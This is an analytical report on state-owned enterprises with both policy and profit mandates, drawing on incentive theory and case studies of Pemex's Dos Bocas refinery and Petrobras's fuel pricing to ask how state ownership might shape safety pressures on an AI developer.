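# State-owned enterprises with both policy and profit goals, and what they suggest about a state-owned AI developer

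## What state-owned enterprises are and how their owners set targets

A state-owned enterprise (SOE) is a company that sells goods or services and that a government controls through ownership. Many national railways, power utilities, oil companies and development banks are SOEs. Unlike a ministry, an SOE has its own legal identity, its own accounts and paying customers. The World Bank's *State Your Business!*, an evaluation of the bank's work on SOE reform, estimates that states control about 90 percent of oil and gas reserves and 55 percent of production. In an OECD working paper, Arikan, Medina and Ruiz Casas (2026) report that the role of SOEs in the world economy has grown significantly since 2000.

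Most governments want more than dividends from these companies. A state railway may have to earn a return while keeping a rural line open, and a state oil company may have to make a profit while holding down the price of petrol. When an owner tells a company to pursue both commercial results and public policy goals, the instruction is called a dual mandate.

Dual mandates have recently become an issue for artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face commercialization pressure, which is pressure to release products early or widely to meet revenue, profit or growth targets. Some states already own AI developers, and in 2026 there were proposals for the US government to take stakes in AI companies. Public ownership might give a developer more time to test its models, but ministers might also impose new deadlines.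 Older state companies have had dual mandates for decades, and their record is the best evidence on which of these to expect.

### Objectives and obligations

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, publishes the standard guidelines on how states should govern their companies and last revised them in 2024. Its companion policy paper, *Public policy objectives of state‑owned enterprises*, draws on a survey of 26 governments and distinguishes two things that officials often confuse.

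A public policy objective is a broad, non-commercial goal that a government assigns to a company it owns, such as securing the energy supply, developing the regions or promoting innovation. A public service obligation is a specific, legally binding duty to provide something that the market would not supply at the desired quality, continuity or price. If the objective is affordable travel for everyone, the obligation might require a state-owned or private railway to run trains on little-used rural routes at regulated fares and a minimum frequency.

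The two also differ in how they are funded and monitored. Under the OECD's scheme, the state should calculate the cost of a service obligation and compensate the company for it, usually under a contract with indicators and reporting duties. The state need not compensate the company for a policy objective, so the cost may come out of profit. The OECD found that governments sometimes word policy objectives loosely, which can make it hard to attach indicators to them and monitor them. Policy and commercial objectives can also overlap. Latvia and Slovenia, for example, list financial returns among their policy objectives.

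A political target is a goal for output, date, price or technology that a government sets for reasons other than the company's profit. It is more concrete than most policy objectives. The government may publish it in a mandate or convey it through the informal steering that the OECD paper warns against.

### The chain from citizens to managers

According to the OECD guidelines, members of the public "should be the ultimate owners of SOEs", and officials who exercise ownership rights act as their trustees. Citizens can influence the companies only through elections and public scrutiny. Parliaments have more power because they can write a company's purposes into law, approve its funding and debate the government's ownership policy, the document that explains why the state owns companies and what it wants from them. Norway's government sends parliament such a document once a term and sorts its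 companies into those with mainly commercial goals and those with mainly public-policy goals.

Ministers have the most power over a state-owned company, and they seldom want the same thing. A finance minister may want dividends while an energy minister wants cheap power. Ministers can provide or refuse capital, order a company to hold its prices, and influence who sits on its board. The ownership body ranks below them and may be a unit in a ministry, a separate agency or a holding company. It votes the state's shares at the general meeting, where shareholders typically elect directors and approve the dividend. It also puts its expectations in writing. Croatia, Lithuania and Ukraine send each company an annual letter of expectations containing performance indicators, and some Lithuanian ownership bodies require quarterly reports on policy objectives. China's ownership body for non-financial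 central enterprises, SASAC, scores managers against a set of indicators.

The board turns these expectations into a strategy, usually hires and pays the chief executive, and in some countries chooses the indicators itself. Managers come last in the chain but know the most about the business.

When a cheap-power objective conflicts with a dividend target, the OECD paper gives ownership bodies and boards the task of resolving the conflict. The board identifies it and reports it to the owner, who sets priorities or finds money. This works only if someone higher up is willing to choose. The 2024 guidelines warn that multiple, contradictory or unclear objectives can make the state a very passive owner or lead it to intervene in decisions that belong to the company.

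The guidelines call for SOEs to earn sustainable returns comparable to those of private competitors, except on public service obligations, according to ifa's *OECD unveils global roadmap for state-owned enterprises*. A state AI developer that followed this advice would face much the same pressure to earn revenue as a private one. It would escape that pressure only if the state deliberately made an exception to the guidelines or failed to apply them.

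### Measured and unmeasured work

At every link in the chain, someone instructs someone else whose work is only partly visible. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The usual remedy is to reward results, but *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why this can do harm when the agent has several duties. Rewarding only some duties draws effort away from the others, which is called the multitask problem. The paper's leading example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also drop the curiosity, creative thinking and writing skills that the test does not capture. Likewise, a factory worker paid by the piece may wear out the machines.

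In the model, an agent divides effort between a measured task (1) and an unmeasured task (2). Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a bonus rate α on the measured result. The rate that serves principal and agent best is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe the agent's cost of effort, and C₁₂ is positive when work on one task makes work on the other more burdensome. The term r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The denominator reflects the familiar result that the bonus should be weaker when the measure is noisy. The second task adds the subtraction in the numerator, so the bonus on the measured task should be lower when the unmeasured work is more valuable or the two tasks compete more for the same effort. The bonus can fall to zero even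 when the measurement is perfect.

Holmstrom and Milgrom applied this to deadlines. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward timely completion, but contracts for home remodelling rarely do, although delays are common and can badly disrupt the household. They argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, while homeowners cannot easily measure care and attention to detail. In their model, when an essential part of the work is not measured, the best linear contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed.

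An invented example shows what this means for safety. The manager of a state company has ten units of effort to divide between raising revenue, which is measured, and safety work. The manager takes some professional satisfaction in both, worth 10 points for the first unit spent on either task, 9 for the second, 8 for the third, and so on. On a fixed salary, the manager does best with five units on each. Now the owner adds a bonus of 4 points for every unit spent on revenue. The sixth and seventh units of revenue work become worth 9 and 8 points, more than the fourth and fifth units of safety work at 7 and 6, so the manager moves two units from safety to revenue. In general, revenue work receives five units plus half the difference between its bonus and the bonus for safety work, which is zero here.

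| What the owner rewards | Bonus per unit on the measured task | Bonus per unit on safety | Effort on the measured task | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed salary | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Revenue | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Launch date | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Launch date, with the manager's job at stake | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Launch date and a safety score of equal weight | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
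| Launch date and a safety score of half the weight | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Replacing a revenue target with a launch date does not improve safety. If the minister cares more about the date than shareholders cared about revenue, the manager puts less effort into safety. That effort recovers when the owner scores safety or stops paying for the competing task. The exact split of effort depends on how much satisfaction the example assumes the manager gets from the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version, effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other, and any bonus on the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured task to zero.

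Scoring safety is harder than it looks in the table. An owner can count completed tests and filed reports more easily than undiscovered faults, so the multitask problem reappears within the safety work. Another remedy in the model is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. In a company, that would mean having safety staff whose pay and careers do not depend on the launch.

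According to an earlier OECD paper, one reason for a state to own a company outright is that some public duties are too complex or changeable to write into a service contract. But such duties are also hard to write into a manager's scorecard. Ownership lets the state insist on them, but does not by itself give it a way to see whether the manager has complied.

### Bargains between politicians and managers

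Holmstrom and Milgrom assume a principal who wants the right things but struggles to measure them. In *Politicians and Firms*, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) instead assume politicians who want political support and know what winning it costs the company.

In their model a politician and a manager bargain over surplus jobs. The company has L workers it does not need, at a wage of w each, and the politician gains from the votes or the quiet that these jobs buy. To win the manager's agreement the politician can arrange a subsidy t from the Treasury. Private owners, including the manager, hold a share α of the company's cash flow (α here has nothing to do with the bonus rate above). The net cost to the Treasury is

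T = αt + (1 − α)wL

In a wholly private company, α is 1 and the Treasury's cost is the subsidy. In a wholly state-owned company, α is 0. The Treasury gets the subsidy back as owner, but it pays the surplus wages through lost profit. If those wages come to 10 million, a private company will want a subsidy of at least 10 million before it agrees to pay them. In a state-owned company, the same 10 million can go unnoticed in a lower dividend.

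Shleifer and Vishny separate the right to a company's cash from the right to decide what it does, and in their model the second matters more. Without bribery, companies use resources more efficiently when managers control employment than when politicians do. Once managers have control, selling more shares changes nothing unless something limits the subsidies that politicians can give to profitable firms. There is therefore no sharp distinction between state-owned and private companies in the model, since a politician with money to offer can bargain with either. If a government bought a stake in an AI developer, the size of the stake would matter less than the powers attached to it.

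Politicians want other things besides jobs. Shleifer and Vishny also cite the Concorde, which French politicians preferred to an airliner with a broader market, and Italian state firms that built plants in the governing party's southern strongholds. An early launch date could replace L in the bargain without changing the logic. The examples are anecdotes chosen to fit the thesis, and none concerns safety. But in one of them, governments in French-speaking Africa often cancelled SOE managers' incentive contracts when the managers began to lay people off, which is hard to explain if the owner means well and merely lacks information.

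### Who pays for losses

A private company that keeps spending more than it earns eventually fails. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" for cases in which this threat is weak. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) wrote that the constraint softens when another institution, typically the state, will cover a firm's excess spending, for example through a subsidy, a tax exemption or a cheap loan. The more a firm expects a rescue, the softer the constraint. Kornai argued that such firms respond less to prices and waste resources.

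A soft budget constraint also has an advantage for a developer of risky technology, because a company that can survive a bad year can postpone a product. But a company that depends on a ministry's goodwill for money has reason to deliver what the ministry wants to announce. Officials also have their own motives for providing the money. In *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, Guriev argues that they keep failing SOEs afloat and gamble on a recovery because a sale would force them to admit a loss for which their superiors would blame them.

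Lin, Cai and Li (1998) argued in *Competition, Policy Burdens, and State-Owned Enterprise Reform* that states pay for bad management because they cannot identify it. Chinese SOEs carried policy burdens. They worked in capital-intensive industries where the country had no comparative advantage, they paid for pensions and redundant workers, and some had to sell energy or transport at suppressed prices. In fairness, the state owed them compensation only for the losses these burdens caused. But only the managers knew how much of a loss came from policy and how much from their own slackness, so the state ended up covering both. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Policy burdens, firm performance, and management turnover*, derived the testable prediction that a manager's job should depend less on the company's results when its policy burdens are heavier.

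Hu, Lin and Yan (2021), in *Incentives, Policy Burdens and Supervision Intensity*, describe how Sichuan province let selected SOEs keep part of their profits during China's post-1978 reforms. In the first half of 1979, profits at 84 pilot firms rose 26 percent, against 17 percent for all industry in the province. When Beijing extended the scheme to the whole country, productivity rose, but managers under-reported profits, the state paid out more in subsidies, and the gains to the treasury vanished. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to supervision, which was close in the pilots and weak afterwards. The choice of pilot firms may also explain part of the difference, since officials, as Hu and colleagues argue, had an incentive to pick firms with relatively good records. The criteria they actually used are now hard to establish.

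In *Policy burden, privatization and soft budget constraint*, Lin and Li (2008) conclude from a formal model that privatizing a state-owned firm makes its soft budget constraint worse if the firm still carries its policy burdens.

Lin and his co-authors attribute the problems of state-owned enterprises to owners' lack of information, while Shleifer and Vishny attribute them to politicians' motives. Better reporting helps owners who lack information, but it does little about politicians who already know that a coal mine loses money and keep it open for the miners' votes. Shleifer and Vishny concede, though, that poor information is a plausible explanation when projects are new and uncertain, as in research and development. AI development is such a case. A minister told that a model needs six more months of safety testing would have trouble knowing whether the delay came from caution or slack.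 A careful manager could find it hard to prove that the testing was needed, and an idle one could use it as an excuse.

### Two hypotheses

The mechanisms pull in different directions, and they leave two hypotheses for the record of actual companies to decide between.

The dampening hypothesis holds that state ownership reduces the pressure to release products, because softer budgets and weaker rewards for revenue let managers wait. It would be supported by a case in which an SOE postponed an opening or a product because of a safety doubt, and its owner accepted the lost income and kept the managers in place. The evidence would be stronger if private firms in the same position had gone ahead. Lateness alone is weak evidence, since a company with a soft budget can also be late through inefficiency.

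The redirection hypothesis holds that managers under state ownership still face pressure, but from political targets instead of commercial ones. It predicts that ministers will set dates, volumes or prices before engineers have said what is feasible, and that managers will put less effort into whatever nobody measures. The strongest evidence would be an accident investigation or audit that traced skipped tests or neglected maintenance to such a target, or a case in which a manager lost their job for missing a deadline but would have kept it after hiding a defect.

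Managers of a state-owned enterprise (SOE) may care less about revenue than they would at a private company, but much more about an inauguration date. The combined pressure is what matters for safety. State ownership may also have neither effect. An SOE with a strict return target and private co-owners may behave much like any other firm in its industry. And if private companies under the same government also adjust their schedules to meet the same political dates, ownership is not the cause.

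## Pemex and its targets for output, tax and opening dates

Petróleos Mexicanos (Pemex) is Mexico's government-controlled oil and gas company. The treasury relies on it for money, and presidents have given it targets for crude, fuel and prices. In 2022 the government opened an unfinished Pemex refinery on the anniversary of a president's election victory, so the company's record is a direct test of whether political dates replace commercial ones.

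### What Mexico asks of Pemex

Tax has long been the heaviest demand on Pemex, which pays a special duty on the oil and gas it extracts. The rate fell from 65 percent in 2019 to 30 percent in 2024, according to *Pemex en la mira 4T 2025* (2026), a review by the think tank Instituto Mexicano para la Competitividad (IMCO). In 2025 the government replaced the duty with the "petroleum duty for well-being".

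The government also wants to raise oil output to 1.8 million barrels a day in 2030 and refine that oil in Mexico. *Pemex pierde ingresos millonarios con el petróleo caro* (Gante, 2026) describes a strategy of reducing or even ending crude exports. The strategy began under President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who governed from December 2018 to September 2024, and his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, has continued it.

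Pemex's policy goals also include jobs and fuel prices. Rocío Nahle, López Obrador's energy minister, credited the new Dos Bocas refinery with 35,236 workers on site and more than 230,000 indirect jobs, according to Mexico Business News' *Doubts Remain Following Dos Bocas' Inauguration*. When world fuel prices rose in 2026, Pemex chose not to use the increase to raise its income. The current energy minister, Luz Elena González, told the Senate that the government had put households' purchasing power first, according to El Financiero's *Refinería de Dos Bocas ayudó a contener inflación en México* (2026).

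Pemex has to meet these demands with the same oil and money. Crude it sends to a Mexican refinery can't also be exported, and selling petrol below the world price leaves less money for drilling, repairs or tax.

### Tax, debt and rescue

In 2025 Pemex made an operating profit of 59.9 billion pesos and paid more than three times that amount in duty. In the first half of 2026 its operating profit was much larger, but duty still equaled 93.6 percent of it, according to IMCO's *Pemex en la mira 2T2026* (2026). The figures below come from the two IMCO reviews.

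| Billion pesos | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 59.9 | 125.0 |
| Oil duty | 194.6 | 117.0 |
| Interest and other financing costs | 150.2 | 77.9 |
| Investment | 228.7 | 114.2 |
| Capital from the government | 396.2 | 100.4 |
| Net loss | 45.2 | 28.0 |

Pemex has more cash to spend than its operating profit suggests, because depreciation reduces profit but uses no cash. The figures in El Punto Crítico's *Registra Pemex pérdidas por 605 millones de dólares* (2026) imply earnings of about 262 billion pesos before interest, tax and depreciation in the first half of 2026. After paying the duty and financing costs, Pemex had roughly 67 billion left, but it invested 114 billion. This left it some 47 billion pesos short before repaying any debt, and 169 billion of debt was due in the second half of the year.

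Pemex's losses have accumulated over many years. At the end of 2011 its assets exceeded its liabilities by 120 billion pesos, but by the end of 2025 it owed 1.98 trillion pesos more than its assets were worth. Crude output, not counting condensates, fell from 2.55 million barrels a day to 1.37 million over the same period.

The state has covered much of the shortfall. According to IMCO, it gave Pemex 1.88 trillion pesos between January 2019 and June 2026 (about $105 billion at the exchange rate of late October 2026), excluding the benefit of the lower duty rate. Squires (2026), in *Pemex Reports $2.6 Billion Annual Loss as Oil Output Falters*, puts support since Sheinbaum took office in October 2024 at more than $40 billion. In 2025 the state provided almost three times as much capital as the budget had approved.

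IMCO calls 2025 the first year since at least 2011 in which Pemex received more from the state than it paid in taxes and duties. But the same may have been true in 2021, when Pemex paid about 307 billion pesos, according to Energía Debate's *Resultados de Pemex* (2026), and received 316 billion in capital, according to IMCO. In the first half of 2026, Pemex again paid more in duty (117 billion pesos) than it received in capital (100 billion).

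This is a soft budget constraint on a large scale, but it did not leave managers with money for the oilfields. The capital Pemex received in 2025 went towards financial debt, and IMCO found no connection between that capital and the amounts Pemex invested or owed to suppliers. Investment fell 38 percent that year, to its lowest level since 2018. The government had planned the cut, since investment still slightly exceeded the approved budget. Investment fell another 21 percent in the first half of 2026.

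Pemex owed its suppliers 506 billion pesos at the end of 2024 and still owed them 374 billion in June 2026, so they were in effect lending to it involuntarily. The 2025 rescue included a 250-billion-peso fund, set up through the state development bank Banobras, to pay suppliers and finance projects. IMCO's *Pemex en la mira* (2025) warned that paying old bills would leave less money for new production.

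As a result, Pemex's financial debt fell from about $85 billion at the end of 2025 to $77.6 billion in September 2026. The government wants Pemex to be financially independent in 2027. IMCO thinks this is unlikely without deep reforms to open new fields and strengthen operations.

Tax explains only part of the decline. Several of Pemex's main fields are ageing fast, as the US broadcaster WSAU reported, and a tax cut would not reverse that. The refining arm also lost 217 billion pesos on its operations up to the third quarter of 2024, according to Energy Magazine's *Pemex pierde más de 217 mil mdp en refinación de gasolinas* (2024). Even though the duty rate fell by more than half, output fell almost 11 percent between 2018 and 2025, according to El Cronista's *Pemex agranda su barril sin fondo*. A likely reason output did not recover is that by then Pemex needed the tax relief for interest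 and unpaid bills.

### Counting barrels

Pemex produced 1.642 million barrels a day of liquid hydrocarbons in the third quarter of 2026, about 9 percent below the 2030 target. The target is a little below the 1.833 million the company produced in 2018.

"Liquid hydrocarbons" covers crude oil and condensates, light liquids produced alongside natural gas. El Economista's *Producción de hidrocarburos de Pemex prolonga su estancamiento* (2026) reported that rising condensate production was making up for falling crude output. El Financiero's *Pemex toca fondo* (2026) reported that crude output fell to 1.336 million barrels a day in August 2026, the lowest on record, while condensates added 301,000.

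Officials have chosen more favorable comparisons. Víctor Rodríguez, then Pemex's chief executive, compared December 2025 with January 2025 and announced a gain of more than 122,000 barrels a day (Mexico News Daily, 2026). Average output for 2025, however, was 7 percent lower than in 2024. In October 2026, Mejía and Campuzano (2026) reported an official figure of 1.76 million barrels a day in *Pemex avanza hacia meta de producción petrolera; refinación creció 81%*. That is over 100,000 more than in Pemex's own quarterly results. The two figures may use different definitions, for example in whether they include private producers.

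In November, Pemex stopped publishing separate figures for crude and condensates, according to Zócalo's *Cae nuevamente producción de Pemex; omite desglose de crudo* (2026). The change hides the figure that looked worst and makes it harder for outsiders to see how much of any progress towards 1.8 million barrels a day comes from crude and how much from condensates. There is no evidence that Pemex made the change because of the output target.

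### The refinery at Dos Bocas

In 2019 López Obrador and Nahle announced a refinery in his home state, Tabasco, that would process 340,000 barrels of crude a day. Its official name is Olmeca, but many people call it Dos Bocas after the nearby port. It was to cost $8 billion and be running by 2023, according to Inspectioneering's *Mexico president says new Pemex refinery will reach full capacity in 2023* (2022). Environmental studies had warned of a high risk of flooding at the site, but the president largely discounted them, according to Argus Media's *Mexico to cut ribbon on refinery despite delays*.

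López Obrador inaugurated the refinery on July 1, 2022. The ceremony celebrated the end of construction and fell exactly four years after his election victory, according to Reuters Events' *Mexico´s Pemex to upgrade its six refineries*. Officially, the government claimed only to have completed the first phase of construction, with testing still to come. Workers told El Economista that little more than 35 percent of the work was complete.

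Officials said the refinery would need months of tests and would probably make no motor fuel until 2023. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters it would not run near capacity until 2025, according to gCaptain's *New Gulf of Mexico oil refinery opens*. López Obrador nonetheless promised full capacity and an end to fuel imports in 2023.

A series of new dates followed. At the inauguration, Nahle promised the first barrel of fuel for December 2022. That December, the president named July 1, 2023, another anniversary of his election, as the new date, with the refinery now planned to run at half capacity, according to Inspectioneering's *Mexico's newest oil refinery now seen working at half capacity in mid-2023* (2022). On September 1, 2023, he said that production was starting that day and would reach 290,000 barrels of gasoline a day by the end of the year, according to Mexico News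 Daily's *AMLO announces start of petroleum production at Olmeca refinery*. The refinery was designed to produce only 170,000 barrels of gasoline a day, plus 120,000 of diesel.

According to Mexico News Daily, Olmeca produced its first diesel in July 2024, two years after the refinery's inauguration, and the government held a second ceremony in August to mark the official start of production. López Obrador then had less than two months left in office. Mexico imported 500,000 barrels a day of oil products in the first half of that year, according to S&P Global (2024).

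Output has since risen unevenly. The refinery processed 126,000 barrels of crude a day in 2025, or 37 percent of capacity, and about 172,000 in the first half of 2026, according to El Economista's *Dos Bocas procesó su menor nivel de crudo en 10 meses* (2026). Throughput fell to 141,000 in June. Pemex reported a recovery to 248,000 in August, or 73 percent of capacity, according to El Imparcial's *Refinería Dos Bocas costó 2.6 veces más de lo previsto* (2026).

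The Olmeca refinery's final cost depends on what one includes. The government put the first phase at $8.9 billion plus $1.4 billion in value-added tax, according to Opportimes' *Olmeca Refinery* (2022). López Obrador conceded a cost of $11 billion to $12 billion in 2022, but that year the newspaper El Universal obtained a government document with a total of just over $20 billion. By August 2026 El Universal's figure had passed $21 billion, about 2.6 times the original budget. Pulso San Luis' *Inyectan millones a refinería Olmeca* (2026) reported in July that spending was continuing.

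### Accidents, maintenance and the rushed opening

For the whole company, Pemex reports the number of accidents per million hours worked and the number of working days lost to accidents. IMCO compiles both figures.

| Period | Accidents per million hours | Days lost per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.54 | 29 |
| 2020 | 0.24 | 13 |
| 2022 | 0.49 | 29 |
| 2025 | 0.28 | 15 |
| January–June 2025 | 0.29 | 14 |
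| January–June 2026 | 0.42 | 26 |

Pemex cut investment deeply in 2025, but accidents became rarer that year and the rise came in 2026. The cut may have contributed to the rise after a delay, but these indices cannot establish that. They also mainly reflect injuries to workers, and a plant can have a good injury record while corrosion or a faulty valve raises the risk of a large explosion.

The most direct evidence linking a political target to maintenance is a 2022 Argus Media report that Pemex had sent money to Olmeca that could have gone to maintaining its existing refineries and to their cokers, the units that turn heavy residue into lighter fuels. Argus did not say how much maintenance Pemex skipped or connect the decision to an accident, so any harm from it is an inference.

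Pemex has also neglected gas capture. It burned or released 699 million cubic feet of natural gas a day in the first half of 2026, 89 percent more than a year earlier and 14 percent of its production. Its sulphur emissions also set a record. The multitask problem would lead us to expect results like these when a government counts barrels of oil and fuel but gives gas losses less weight, although a shortage of money for equipment would have the same effect.

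A failure in the Olmeca refinery's power plant shut it down in June 2026, according to Forbes México's *Refinería Olmeca está en proceso de arranque tras falla* (2026). Earlier that month, *La refinería de Dos Bocas enfrenta un nuevo problema* (Gante, 2026) reported failures in the refinery's coker and a pile of coke, the coker's solid by-product, too large for the site's infrastructure to handle.

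The columnist Torres (2026), in *Se 'pandean' las refinerías en un momento decisivo*, blames the refinery's unstable operation on the rush to start it in 2022, which in his view left its units poorly matched. That is plausible but unproven, because the engineers had two more years before the refinery produced any fuel, and new refineries often run badly at first. To prove it, an investigation would have to trace a particular fault to work that someone hurried or skipped for the ceremony.

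### The case for self-sufficiency

López Obrador argued that earlier governments had sold Mexico's crude abroad and bought back petrol and diesel, leaving the country exposed to foreign prices. The 2026 fuel crisis strengthened this argument. Na'a and Mejía (2026) reported in *Refinería Olmeca en Dos Bocas, clave ante alza en combustibles y desabasto* that Sheinbaum called the Olmeca refinery key given rising fuel prices and shortages. González told the Senate that the refinery's fuel had reduced inflationary pressure and dependence on imports.

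Much of this is right. Pemex's refineries processed 1.143 million barrels of crude a day in the third quarter of 2026, the most since 2014. Olmeca made 27 percent of the national refining system's fuels in July, according to El Financiero's *Refinería Olmeca lidera producción de combustibles en México* (2026). Pemex (2026) reported that the cost of fuel imports fell 23 percent in the first quarter. In a shortage, a working domestic refinery has value that annual profit may not reflect.

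The effect on inflation is less clear. A refinery can sell its petrol at the world price wherever it is. Mexican drivers paid less because Pemex gave up income, and the government could also have lowered prices by exporting crude and using the proceeds to subsidise imported fuel. Gante reported that Pemex was missing out on large sums in 2026 because it had so little crude left to export while oil was above $100 a barrel. In August its exports were 45 percent lower than a year earlier.

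Pemex also told investors that refining had become profitable, but that profit probably depends on crude recorded at far less than foreign buyers would have paid. IMCO's breakdown shows an operating profit of 147 billion pesos for the refining arm in the first half of 2026. It also shows sales of only 97 billion pesos for the exploration arm, although all the crude that arm produced would have been worth around 350 billion at the export price. Pemex as a whole lost money despite high oil prices.

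As for ending imports in 2023, the government missed that target by a wide margin. Mexico was still paying for imported fuel in 2026.

### Revenue needs and political targets

Pemex invested too little mainly because its cash went to duty, interest and old bills, which met the revenue needs of the treasury and creditors more than its own. Private oil companies also pay heavy taxes and service their debts, but few would owe a duty of three times their operating profit and then depend on the same government for new capital.

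The opening dates, the campaign against imports and the restraint on fuel prices were political. A company seeking revenue would have exported more crude in 2026 and charged more for petrol. The output target was both political and financial, since extra oil supplies the refineries and brings in tax. The two goals conflicted most openly over what to do with crude at $100 a barrel, and Pemex followed the political one.

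Olmeca partly supports the redirection hypothesis. The president held his ceremony on the chosen date although the plant could not yet make fuel, and he kept announcing dates that it could not meet. State money then paid for two more years of work, which looks like the patience that the dampening hypothesis predicts. But there is no sign that safety concerns caused the delay. Missing the real deadline also seems to have done little harm to Octavio Romero, who was Pemex's chief executive at the inauguration and still held the job at the second ceremony in 2024.

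A refinery cannot produce diesel until its units work, whatever date a president sets, so the opening ceremony took place on the political date and the fuel came later. An AI developer with the same deadline would lack this protection, because it could release a model that runs well enough to demonstrate but has not finished its safety tests.

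## Petrobras and the state as one shareholder among others

The Brazilian government controls Petróleo Brasileiro (Petrobras), the national oil and gas company. Unlike Pemex, Petrobras has private co-owners, who hold most of its equity and trade its shares in São Paulo and New York. That makes it the closest oil-company comparison for an AI developer that a government only partly owns, as in the 2026 proposals for US government stakes. Private investors lose money when a minister holds down a price or orders an expensive ship, so they have a reason to resist.

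### Who votes and who gets paid

Petrobras describes itself as "a government-controlled private company". It has common shares, which carry votes, and preferred shares, which generally carry none but have priority for dividends. According to Petrobras' *Shareholding Structure*, the federal government holds 50.26 percent of the common shares but only 29.02 percent of the total capital. The holdings of BNDES, the state development bank, bring the state's share of the capital to 37.06 percent. Foreign investors own 45.89 percent.

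The board elected in 2026 has six members nominated by the government, four chosen by minority investors and one who represents employees, according to Particle.news' *Petrobras Shareholders Elect Guilherme Mello to Lead Board*. Mello, a Planning Ministry official, won the chair with 58.91 percent of the votes cast. Since holders of 90.42 percent of the voting shares took part, the government had about 56 percent of the votes at the meeting, which means few private investors can have supported him. The same meeting approved a 114-billion-real investment budget with 84.56 percent of the vote, so most private votes backed the spending.

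Petrobras lists its chief executive, Magda Chambriard, as a director named by the controlling shareholder. In practice, the president of Brazil chooses the chief executive. Temóteo (2026) reported in *Se der Flávio* that before the October 2026 presidential runoff, investors were asking aides to the opposition candidate, Flávio Bolsonaro, whom he would put in the job.

Owning only part of Petrobras made political favors cheaper for the government than full ownership would have, because private investors bore part of the loss. Suppose the government has Petrobras give up 10 billion reais of income to keep diesel cheap. At Brazil's 34 percent corporate tax rate, the treasury loses 3.4 billion in tax. The owners lose the other 6.6 billion, of which about 2.4 billion falls on the state and BNDES and 4.2 billion on private investors. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a manager who controls the company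 can demand a subsidy before accepting such a cost. Petrobras's private owners lacked the votes to demand one.

### Fuel prices from 2011 to 2014

World oil prices rose above $100 a barrel in 2011 and mostly stayed there until mid-2014. Brazilians were buying more cars and burning more fuel, and Petrobras's refineries could not keep up, so the company imported growing amounts of petrol and diesel. Inflation reached 6.5 percent in 2011, the top of the central bank's permitted range, and President Dilma Rousseff's government did not want fuel prices to push it higher.

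Brazil had formally freed fuel prices in 2002, so the government limited them through Petrobras's board, which the finance minister, Guido Mantega, chaired, rather than by law. At first it could soften the conflict with a fuel tax called CIDE. When Petrobras raised its refinery prices, the government cut the tax by a similar amount, and drivers noticed little. By June 2012 the tax was zero and could not be cut further.

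From then on, the company absorbed more of the difference. If a litre of imported diesel cost 1.60 reais and Petrobras sold it for 1.40, to use invented figures, it lost 20 centavos on each litre. It also earned less than it could have on fuel from its own refineries. Rising sales increased the loss. So did the fall of the real in 2013, because Petrobras bought imports in dollars and sold them in reais. The refining division lost about 23 billion reais in 2012 and 18 billion in 2013.

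The most often quoted estimate of the total cost is about $40 billion for 2011 to 2014. Any estimate depends on assumptions about freight and on whether it includes forgone income as well as cash lost on imports. Petrobras later recovered part of the cost by keeping its prices above import cost after world oil prices collapsed at the end of 2014.

Two episodes show how the policy worked. In November 2013 the board announced a new pricing method meant to align domestic and world prices, but it kept the formula secret, and the shares fell sharply. A year later Petrobras raised petrol and diesel prices less than two weeks after Rousseff won re-election.

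Petrobras was investing about $40 billion a year at the time and borrowed to cover what its earnings did not. Its gross debt rose from roughly $70 billion at the end of 2010 to $132 billion at the end of 2014. Cheap fuel cannot explain all of that increase, because the investment programme would have required heavy borrowing anyway. BEG/CEE-UT's *NOCs and Oil Price*, a comparison of national oil companies by researchers at the University of Texas, shows Petrobras's long-term debt rising from 71 percent of equity in 2013 to 103 percent in 2014. The average for the ten companies with positive equity was 46 percent. Write-downs that year also raised Petrobras's ratio by shrinking its equity. By 2015 the rating agency Moody's no longer rated Petrobras's debt investment grade.

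### Output targets and equipment made in Brazil

In 2006 Petrobras found oil in the pre-salt, rock under a thick layer of salt beneath the deep Atlantic. The government saw the oil as a way to finance development and build a shipbuilding industry. In 2010 it sold Petrobras the rights to 5 billion barrels for $42.5 billion in a deal tied to a $70 billion share issue. Parliament also made the company the sole operator of new pre-salt fields, with a stake of at least 30 percent in each. Petrobras had to keep pace with the government's auctions even if it lacked the money or staff.

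Its own plans promised very fast growth. The table gives the targets in successive business plans for crude output in Brazil in 2020.

| Business plan | Target for 2020 (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 4.9 |
| 2012–2016 | 4.2 |
| 2015–2019 | 2.8 |
| Actual output in 2020 | about 2.3 |

Maria das Graças Foster, who became chief executive in 2012, told investors that the earlier targets had been unrealistic. The targets were not purely political, since the discoveries were very large and private analysts were enthusiastic too. But the board that approved them had a government majority, and it was also holding down the income meant to pay for them.

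Local-content rules, which set the minimum share of equipment and services that an oil company must buy in Brazil, made the schedule harder to meet. The contract for Libra, a giant field that the government auctioned in 2013, required 37 percent in exploration and between 55 and 59 percent in development. Companies that fell short faced fines. Brazilian shipyards had built few large vessels for decades, so some of the yards Petrobras was ordering from did not yet exist.

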